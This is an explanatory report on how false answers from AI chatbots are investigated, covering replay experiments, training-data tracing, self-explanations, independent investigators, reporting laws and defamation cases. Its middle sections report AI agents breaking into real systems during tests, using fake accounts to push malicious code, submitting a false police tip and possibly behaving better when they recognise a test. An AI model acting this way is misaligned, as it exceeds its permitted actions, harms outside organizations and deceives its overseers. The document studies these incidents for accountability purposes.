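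They still can't be certain that the page caused the wrong answer the voter received. The rate fell from 7% to 1%, so about six in seven false answers apparently depended on the page, assuming that it never turned a false answer into a true one. The page therefore probably caused hers. But the estimate is based on only 16 false answers, and the true share could be below half.

The test doesn't show why the search returned an old page or why the model followed it only occasionally. It also doesn't show what caused the two remaining false answers, which could have come from another page, the model's weights or random sampling. Removing the page also shortened the input, which might itself have affected the answers. Reviewers can check this by removing an irrelevant page instead, or by replacing the old page with the current one.

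Removing inputs one at a time can also miss a cause. If two old pages both give the wrong date and either is enough to mislead the model, removing only one will change little, and neither page will appear to be a cause. Reviewers then have to remove both together.

The strongest evidence that such tests work comes from *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026). They built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts, then has an AI agent edit the prompt and measure what changes. In one case, the explanation of a short program by Google's Gemma model wrongly gave a function's range as 2 to 9, instead of 2 to 11, in 26 of 30 runs. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had led to the error. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

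That is about as definite a cause as an investigator could hope for, and each complete investigation cost $1 to $2. The method doesn't require the model's weights, so an outsider could use it if the company supplied the full input.

But these results come from errors far more frequent than the voter's. To build their test questions, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect only if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The outdated page added six points, so it would have counted as having no effect. Such thresholds make sense for a study that uses 30 runs per test, but an incident review of a rare error with serious consequences needs hundreds of runs.

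### Comparing versions

When the chatbot starts giving false answers after an update, reviewers can run the recorded input through the old and new versions. If the old model gives no false deadlines in 200 replays with the same pages and the new one gives 14, the update almost certainly made this error more common.

Comparing the old and new versions of a system narrows the search for the cause of a false answer but doesn't complete it, because an update usually combines many changes, as OpenAI's over-agreeable version of GPT-4o did. Only the developer can separate the effects of these changes, by training or assembling versions that differ in one respect, and it needs a good change log to know where to start. The comparison is impossible if the developer has retired the old version without keeping a copy.

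### Tracing an answer to its training data

The hypothetical chatbot still had an error rate of about 1% after the outdated page was removed. If those errors came from the model's weights, the next question is which training documents caused them.

The direct test is to retrain the model without a suspect document and see whether the error disappears, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even approximate versions require hundreds of rounds of retraining.

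Researchers therefore use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a document. The software calculates the direction in which each training example pushes the model's weights, and the direction that would make the answer under investigation more likely. It gives a high score to examples that push the weights in that second direction. An exact calculation would also have to account for how all the weights interact, which is impossible at this scale, so every practical method uses an approximation.

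In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores pick out the right documents. They trained small language models, then trained a second version of each without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those mentioning both Warsaw and Poland. They focused on facts that only the first version knew, since it had presumably learned these from the removed sentences. Of the ten training examples with the highest scores for such a fact, at most 35% directly supported it in one set of training text and at most 26% in a second set from Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, one leading method mostly picked sentences that mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France.

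For facts with a reasonable amount of support in the training text, removing the supporting sentences lowered the models' accuracy by only three to four percentage points, from about 20%. Earlier research that Sindlinger and colleagues cite suggests that models can often reach the right answer through related facts or by favouring common answers. A false answer, like a true one, may therefore not depend on any particular sentence in the training text.

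A single document may also leave no lasting trace in a model, so an investigator may be unable to link a false answer to a web page that appeared only once in training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of one training example by retraining, which normally takes too much compute to be practical. They trained 32 small models, some of them identical except for a short passage that appeared once, early in training. Fifty steps later, the models trained on the passage predicted it better than those trained without it, in every comparison. By the end of training, more than 9,000 steps later, the difference was too small to detect. The effect of an example near the end of training might have lasted, and larger models may retain more.

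Tracing a false answer is easier when the investigator already has a list of documents that might be responsible. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models on invented encyclopedia articles, then tried to identify the article behind each answer. It included decoy articles on the same topic with the crucial fact removed. Its methods usually beat ordinary text search, which suggests that a developer could check a few hundred known pages about registration deadlines more reliably than its entire training data. But an article that supports an answer may not be the one that produced it. In the evaluation by Jiao and colleagues, no method was best at every task, and simpler techniques sometimes did as well as specialized ones.

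A more basic weakness of these methods for factual failures is that an influence function ranks the training examples for any answer, including a pure guess. For the three false birthdays, it would have produced three lists of "influential" documents, and an investigator might have blamed the top document in each. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unwarranted blame. For now, a high score alone is enough reason to look at a document, but not to name its publisher as the source of an error.

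### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

A chatbot's explanation of its own false answer can be wrong, though it will usually sound reasonable. Asking for one is the easiest way to investigate, but the chatbot might say that it relied on an outdated source even when the logs contain no search.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that the model writes its explanation in a new computation, which starts from the conversation so far, including the false answer. This computation may not use whatever produced the answer, so the model may construct a plausible story from the text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the story can also change from one run to the next.

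An apologetic explanation isn't necessarily more accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age, then showed them the right answer and asked them to explain their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical and mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, but it was also the model most affected by that bias.

Anthropic made the mistake of trusting the models' account when it investigated the break-ins. In July 2026 it reported that the models had apparently attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. In its later assessment, the company conceded that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had written. Replays had undermined the first explanation. Investigators added evidence that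 one model's target was real, near the point where the model committed to a harmful plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from carrying out the original plan.

Self-explanations do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict how a model would answer related questions. Seeing its explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions for the best models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models also tend to identify more accurately which parts of a question affected their answer. But these results don't show that a model can observe its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained models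 to predict their own behaviour and found that a different model, trained on the same examples, predicted it equally well.

Tools that read a model's internal activity are not yet a good substitute. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of them to an AI agent that had to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour, and none made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone. An investigator can reasonably use the chatbot's explanation, or one of these tools, to decide what to test first. If the chatbot attributes its answer to an old page, the investigator should replay the question without that page.

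### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides could test their views on the same random samples of false answers, drawn by several companies from ordinary use with the full inputs preserved. Investigators would replay each question a few hundred times, then remove the ingredients one at a time and in combination. If one or two ingredients accounted for most of the errors in most cases, incident reviews could treat false answers much like other faults. If the error rate hardly changed whichever ingredients they removed, and the wrong answers varied from run to run like the three birthdays, the statistical view would be right about most failures.

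The sample has to be random because the existing evidence favours cases where a cause can be found. Companies publish postmortems when their engineers have found one. Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of explanations, but they filtered their test cases for a coherent cause and dropped unstable behaviour, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after trivial changes to the prompt. Neither source shows how often a competent investigation fails to find a cause.

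Errors that persist after every removal would need a second experiment, because changing the input can't distinguish a falsehood the model learned from one it guessed. Researchers could plant known errors in the training text of some models, leave other facts out, and test whether tracing methods can tell the two kinds of false answer apart. *DataDignity* and the study by Sindlinger and colleagues already contain most of what this experiment needs. The results might not apply to the largest commercial models, and only the developers of those models could check.

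## Who should investigate: the developer, the deployer or an outside body

The developer usually has the best evidence about a false answer and the most to lose from it, while investigators with less at stake usually know less. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* describes the developer's conflict on the first day after a serious event. The lab can reach the technical evidence faster than anyone else, but it is under commercial and political pressure to offer a coherent story.

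### What each investigator knows

Suppose a county government puts a chatbot on its website, using a model rented from an AI company, and the chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline.

The AI company can examine the model, compare versions and check whether other customers' chatbots make the same error. But finding that the model tends to ignore the dates on web pages will worry every customer, while finding that the county supplied an outdated page will worry only the county. The company can reach the more comfortable conclusion without lying if it stops looking once it has found the old page.

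The county knows when the deadline changed, who was supposed to update the page and how many voters have complained. It can also contact some of those voters while there is still time to help them. But it can't tell whether the model's training caused the failure, and it would prefer to blame the model. A small county may also have no engineer to run the replays.

An outside investigator, such as a regulator or a university team, has no product to protect, but it also has no records and often no right to demand them. Whoever supplies the records can therefore influence the findings by choosing what to hand over.

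### Anthropic revises its own findings

Anthropic's inquiry into the break-ins that Claude models committed during security tests is a good example of a developer investigating itself. The break-ins were not factual failures, but the company published three accounts of them in six weeks, so outsiders can see how its conclusions changed.

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. It searched about 141,000 test runs, had identified three incidents by the next day, and notified the affected organizations on July 27. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. By then it had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. An outside body could hardly have started this inquiry, because nobody outside Anthropic seems to have known about the incidents.

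The July account described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", attributing them more to how Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had set up the tests than to the models' behaviour. On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The full assessment in September gave these faults much more weight, and Anthropic admitted in it that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

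Two other findings changed. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself once it recognized that its target was real. When investigators replayed that run from different points, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also discovered a fourth incident. Its first search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts that the company found in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

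All three corrections made Anthropic look worse. The company says its first account had weaknesses because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, which is a good reason, since the affected organizations needed to know. But haste alone should produce errors in both directions. If each error were equally likely to favour the company or count against it, all three would favour the company one time in eight. This is at most suggestive of bias, especially since the three errors come from one inquiry and may share a cause.

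Anthropic corrected itself before any outside investigator had reported on these incidents, which defenders of self-investigation can cite as evidence. But it knew that METR would probably examine the same records, and it found the fourth incident because it was preparing for that examination. The prospect of an outside review may have improved the internal one, which would be a benefit even if METR found nothing new.

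Anthropic could have made its corrections easier to find. It added a dated note to the July post after misnaming an evaluation, but published its much larger change of view in separate posts. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that a dated correction preserves what an organization knew, what changed and why. Axios followed this newsroom practice in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, adding an editor's note to the original story to explain that the models had not "escaped" their test environment.

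METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR an initial eight weeks, which both sides can extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As of November 23, the list of updates on METR's website included no report on the incidents. That list omits some of METR's work, but no outside findings appear to be public yet, so readers still have only Anthropic's word for its revised account.

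In a related case, a second outside body, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions during one of the institute's own tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that this model was the most aggressive of those they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. AISI was not neutral, because it had run the test, but involving a second investigator still showed which conclusion was uncertain. The same doubt could arise over a false answer if a model answers more carefully when it recognizes a replay as a test.

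### What outsiders have been allowed to see

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company divided the inquiry by expertise. OpenAI reconstructed the events, the security firm CrowdStrike validated the main findings, and the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research assessed how the models had behaved.

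In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about the terms of their investigation. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They had seven questions to answer, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. The researchers were supposed to spend two days at the company, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, but the researchers could tell readers whether important information was missing.

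The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Commenters on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, noticed that the main model used for this analysis had played a minor part in the incident. The researchers could not question the model that had played the largest part because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own staff.

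Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't face this dilemma because they don't need an invitation.

One LessWrong commenter concluded that nobody should call the outside report independent, because OpenAI could refuse future access to anyone whose findings it disliked. flyingpenguin's blog post *METR DFIR Role* goes further and argues that placing investigators inside the company is itself the conflict of interest. The post points out that the first two visits relied on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)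 notes that the company's full report covered a longer period than the outside one.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only a finished model will miss problems that arise earlier in development, so they need the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to do such work. Critics of embedded investigators object mainly to the company's control over access. A law could address both concerns by giving investigators deep access that the company cannot withdraw.

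Outside investigators can feasibly be given deep access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of it at OpenAI. It is harder to settle what they may publish afterwards. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review of part of its August risk report, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers had to trust its judgement.

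Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle in a review of a false answer, because the question, the retrieved page and the reply reveal little about how a company trains its models. The user's privacy is a bigger concern, unless the user consents.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

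For the first two months, it made no difference who was best placed to investigate this factual failure. The police had received the text without asking a question, and presumably had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had the records, but no complaint had prompted it to search them. An outside investigator would have had no leads.

The break-ins had a similar problem. Anthropic told the first three organizations within days of finding the incidents, but the fourth incident dated from January and went unnoticed until August. In both cases, better monitoring would have helped sooner than a more independent investigator, though an outsider could usefully check whether the monitoring works.

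The police had good reason to object, even though the tip did no apparent harm. If an officer had taken it seriously, detectives might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and they would have needed to know immediately where it came from. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal, but a developer can't easily judge how a false statement might affect another organization. The recipient should at least have the chance to correct the developer's assessment.

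### What the law requires

European and American laws now require companies to report some AI incidents but leave most of the investigating to them. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. According to Sidhu and colleagues' summary of the rules, a provider must report a serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

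These deadlines run from when the provider learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the first part of the delay in Philadelphia. After reporting, the provider must investigate. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. That rule would preserve much of the evidence that replays depend on. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* points out that Article 73 and the draft guidance on it explain what to report and when, but not how to conduct the investigation.

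Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026, but it has little practical effect so far. The EU has moved to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027. Even then, the article usually won't cover an ordinary chatbot. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intended, such as screening job applicants, so a chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because somebody asks it about a ballot.

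Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. It is the European rule most likely to cover a false answer from a major chatbot, but only if the harm is serious enough.

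California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
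- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model, outside a test designed to provoke it, that gets around its developer's controls and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally set its own thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition. Neither law puts a reporting duty on a company that only deploys someone else's model, such as an airline with a rented chatbot.

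Few factual failures meet any of these tests. The table applies them to some invented cases:

| False answer and result | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Invented refund rule costs a passenger $600 | No | No |
| False accusation damages someone's reputation | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
| Wrong deadline costs 2,000 people their vote | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
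| Wrong drug dose kills one patient | Yes, if Article 55 or 73 covers the developer | No |

The refund is below every threshold, and in practice so are most wrong dates and invented quotations. The false answer in the last row, which kills a single patient, is not a critical safety incident in California or New York because it involves no stolen weights, loss of control or deception of the developer. The victim's family could sue, but the developer would not have to report the death under those states' rules. Other laws may apply, particularly if the chatbot is part of a medical device.

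The state laws target catastrophes, and lawmakers may reasonably have left ordinary errors to other rules. But neither law adds up small harms. If a chatbot gives 10,000 voters the wrong deadline, no single answer approaches the threshold, and the total doesn't count because nobody was injured. Under the same definition, Anthropic's disclosure of the break-ins was probably voluntary in California.

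### Hybrid reporting and an accident board

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, have proposed a hybrid system in which companies would have to report serious incidents and could choose to report lesser ones. Members of the public could also report incidents. In later work that Sidhu and colleagues summarize, Dixon and Frase (2025) of CSET list what every report should contain, including the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. They count near misses as incidents, so the Philadelphia tip would qualify, though whether Anthropic had to report it would depend on the threshold the authorities set for mandatory reports.

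Public reporting is the part that would help most with factual failures, because users and the people described in false answers often notice errors before the company does. It would also attract many complaints, probably more than IPSO receives, since chatbots produce far more text than newspapers. Somebody would have to sort them, and a person who has only a screenshot can't supply the technical data. The authorities could deal with much of this by grouping reports of the same error and asking the company for its logs once a group reached a certain size.

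Under voluntary reporting, the most careful companies would report the most failures and could look the worst, as newspapers with good corrections policies do. Sidhu and colleagues note that industries with a longer safety record collect reports of near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Confidential reports would help, but they would keep the information from the public.

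Others want an investigator with legal powers. The LessWrong commenter who rejected OpenAI's outside review as not truly independent called for access like the NTSB's in air crash investigations. If companies would not grant this voluntarily, the commenter thought legislators should consider requiring investigations of incidents above a set severity. A board with subpoena powers could investigate without a company's permission and ask why the company had ignored earlier warnings, a question that OpenAI's terms ruled out.

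One objection to an outside board is that a chatbot's records may disappear within 30 days, unlike the wreckage from a crash. The board could preserve these records only if companies were already required to keep them. A national board would also have trouble getting records from a foreign developer. If a model's weights are freely available, the developer may have no logs at all, because other organizations run the model on their own computers.

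A board could also make companies less willing to look for incidents. Anthropic searched its old transcripts voluntarily, and a company that expected a compulsory investigation of every case it found might search less thoroughly. Legislators could reduce this risk by penalizing companies that fail to look and being lenient with those that disclose promptly. The objection is serious, but it also applies to mandatory reporting, and airlines still look for faults even though aviation has compulsory investigations.

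Funding outside investigators looks like a smaller obstacle than it did a few years ago. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, some of it for investigating AI incidents. Donations let an investigator operate without depending on the companies' fees, but they don't give it a right to see the logs.

### Dividing the work by severity

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log misbehaviour by AI agents systematically and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases. Those researchers would have access to the models, complete transcripts and staff, and would be able to search the training data. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts.

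The same approach could work for factual failures:

| Severity | Who investigates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and easily put right | The deployer, with help from the developer; outsiders check a random sample | Wrong museum opening hours |
| Serious for individuals, or repeated many times | Developer and deployer, each giving its own account; an outsider reviews the records | Wrong voting deadline in 10,000 answers |
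| Death, serious injury or widespread loss of rights | An outside body with legal powers; the companies supply specialists | Wrong drug dose that kills a patient |

At every level, the deployer would be responsible for correcting the answer and warning users.

This division would use scarce investigators better than sending every case to an outside body, which is impossible because there are so many false answers. It would also be more credible than leaving every case to the developer. A third option is to let outside investigators choose the cases they find most instructive, as England's health investigators do. They might learn more per case, but someone harmed in a less instructive case would have no assurance of an independent inquiry.

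The main weakness of dividing cases by severity is that somebody has to judge the severity first, and the company usually has the facts. It could underestimate the number of people affected and keep the case. Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low even though it apparently didn't want to hide any. The triggers for an outside investigation should therefore include some that the company doesn't control, such as 20 similar complaints to a regulator or a request from the person harmed. Random checks of minor cases would give companies another reason to classify cases honestly.

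Severity is also a poor guide to how much investigators could learn from an incident. A near miss with an unfamiliar cause may deserve an outside review more than a serious failure with a well-understood cause.

Researchers could test how much outside investigation improves on the developer's own. They would take a random sample of incidents that developers had already investigated and give the original records to an outside team that hadn't seen the developers' conclusions. Suppose the team re-examined 60 cases and found no important errors. That would happen only about one time in twenty if developers got 5% of their investigations wrong, so self-investigation with occasional checks would look adequate for cases like those in the sample.

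If the outside team found many errors and most favoured the developer, that would support handing more cases to outsiders. Many errors in both directions would suggest that developers needed better methods or more time. The BBC's failed inquiry into Martin Bashir and Anthropic's July account both erred in the organization's favour. But people remember and study such cases because they went wrong, so only a random sample could show how typical they are.

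A second comparison would show how much access outsiders need. Two teams could investigate the same false answers, one with only the logs and prompts and the other with the model and training data as well. If they usually reached the same conclusion, regulators could demand much less access from developers, and deployers could arrange most outside reviews themselves. If they often disagreed, an outside body without access to the model would be a poor substitute for the developer, however independent it was.

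## Blame, publicity and legal liability

The findings about a false answer may end up in court, no matter who investigates it. Suppose an engineer writes in a postmortem that the first complaint about a wrong ballot deadline arrived on October 19 and nobody read it for two weeks. Other engineers can learn from that sentence, so they want a promise that nobody will punish the people it describes. An editor would want the company to admit this in public, and the misinformed voters want some remedy. The company's lawyers would rather the engineer had not written it down, because a voter's lawyer could read it to a judge.

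Whether the lawyers are right to worry depends on how courts treat false AI output. Courts have issued only a few rulings so far, and they have reached different conclusions.

### Air Canada's refund rule

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

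In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and had cost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another.

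Before the case, an Air Canada employee had conceded by email that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Rivers recounted this admission, of a kind that lawyers fear, but did not rely on it in finding the airline negligent. Air Canada hurt its case more by withholding evidence. It cited contract terms without supplying them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, and Rivers assumed that any such evidence would not have helped it. Nobody explained why the chatbot had invented the rule, and the tribunal did not need an explanation to reach its decision.

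### Libel cases in the United States

Libel claims are harder to win under American law. A private person generally has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026) summarizes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, that Walters had not proved fault, and that he had suffered no damage. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and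 found within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

The ruling on fault matters most for later cases. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this standard would make the company liable no matter how careful it had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that little can be learned from such a weak case, and that judging a market leader by industry practice largely means judging it by its own practice.

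The think tank AEI argues that the result rewards AI companies for being open about their products' faults. That is true of general warnings, which are easy to issue but don't identify which answers are wrong. Disclosing a particular failure is riskier because it shows that the company knew about it.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, based two lawsuits on what companies knew. He sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologized publicly and admitted that the company's first fix had not addressed the underlying problem. The parties settled in August without a ruling, and Starbuck began advising Meta on political bias in AI. Kaplan's admission evidently didn't prevent a quick settlement, though it may have increased the settlement's cost.

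Starbuck then sued Google over 22 statements its AI products produced between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage she had to accept his allegations as true and decide only whether he could conceivably win. The decision therefore doesn't contradict *Walters*, which the Georgia court decided after both sides had gathered evidence.

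According to the complaint, Starbuck used posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024 to alert Google to earlier falsehoods, then wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. Law professor Eugene Volokh had written on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that continuing to publish after such warnings might show actual malice by the company, regardless of the state of the AI.

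Under the Supreme Court's rules, though, Starbuck must eventually prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible for the statements knew they were false or were reckless about whether they were true. Google objected that he had written to its lawyers, not its engineers. The judge would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the output, and noted that refusing to retract a false statement can support a finding of actual malice.

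The judge also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the alleged statements of Google's chatbot about itself. These said that it had an engineered bias against him and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google pointed out that the rest of his complaint depends on the chatbot being unreliable. That is a good objection, because a model's account of its own workings is weak evidence, and a model cannot count its users unless it is given the figures. But Google will need records to refute the number convincingly, and a careful incident review would produce them.

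The case most likely to test ordinary negligence concerns Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. The company says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, included a false claim that the state attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales. According to the complaint, none of the sources Google cited supported the claim, and one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract despite reassurances from Wolf River's chief executive. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

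In January 2026 a federal judge returned Wolf River's libel suit against Google to state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). The judge did not consider whether Google had been negligent. Volokh thinks the claim is much stronger than earlier ones, since Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost contracts. If the case goes to trial, the jury may have to decide what a careful company does to prevent false summaries, a question on which Walters offered no evidence.

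### A German injunction and a Norwegian complaint

A German court has held Google responsible for an AI Overview. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme produced a summary with claims that the publisher lured customers into subscriptions. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. According to the Munich Regional Court I (2026), Google replied by email that it could not process the complaint and referred them to an online form. The lawyers filled in the form, but a search on February 10 still returned much the same claims, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

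On May 28 the court prohibited Google from repeating the claims. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google's software had combined material from several websites into a new text. Some of the claims appeared on none of the cited pages, so the publisher had no website to sue for them, and nobody might be responsible if Google counted as a mere intermediary.

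Google also argued that it labels the summaries as AI-generated and links to sources. The court answered that a casual reader sees a complete answer and has no reason to check it. OpenAI's warnings had counted in its favour in Georgia, but the only known reader there was a journalist familiar with ChatGPT's errors. The injunction against Google is preliminary, and Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that the company said it would appeal. In 2025, a Frankfurt court rejected a similar request from plastic surgeons because it found that the summary, read as a whole, was not false. It accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary.

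A company can't easily comply with an order never to repeat a statement if its AI system answers partly by chance. Each violation of the Munich order carries a fine of up to €250,000. As an invented example, suppose a repair cuts the rate of a false claim from 7% to 0.1%, and 40,000 people then ask the question. Around 40 of them would still receive the claim, and the fines could in theory total €10 million. A German court would have to find fault before fining the company, and would be unlikely to impose the maximum each time. But the company would still need to replay the question thousands of times to know whether it was complying.

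Data protection law offers another route, which does not require proof of lost customers or a damaged reputation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The reply also included true details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

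The complaint relies on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies in Norway and requires organizations to keep personal data accurate. By the time it was filed, ChatGPT had gained web search and no longer repeated the story. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that a disclaimer did not excuse it. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. Blocking answers about Holmen would not satisfy that demand. On the complaint's reasoning, a false answer about a person breaches a duty owed to him even if nobody else saw it.

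### How the law shapes an inquiry

These cases give companies a reason to handle complaints quickly. Once someone has told a company about a falsehood, the company will find it much harder to call the next repetition an innocent mistake. Ignoring the complaint is also risky, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as a sign of actual malice. A company is probably in the worst position if its engineers have identified the error in writing and its managers then leave it in place.

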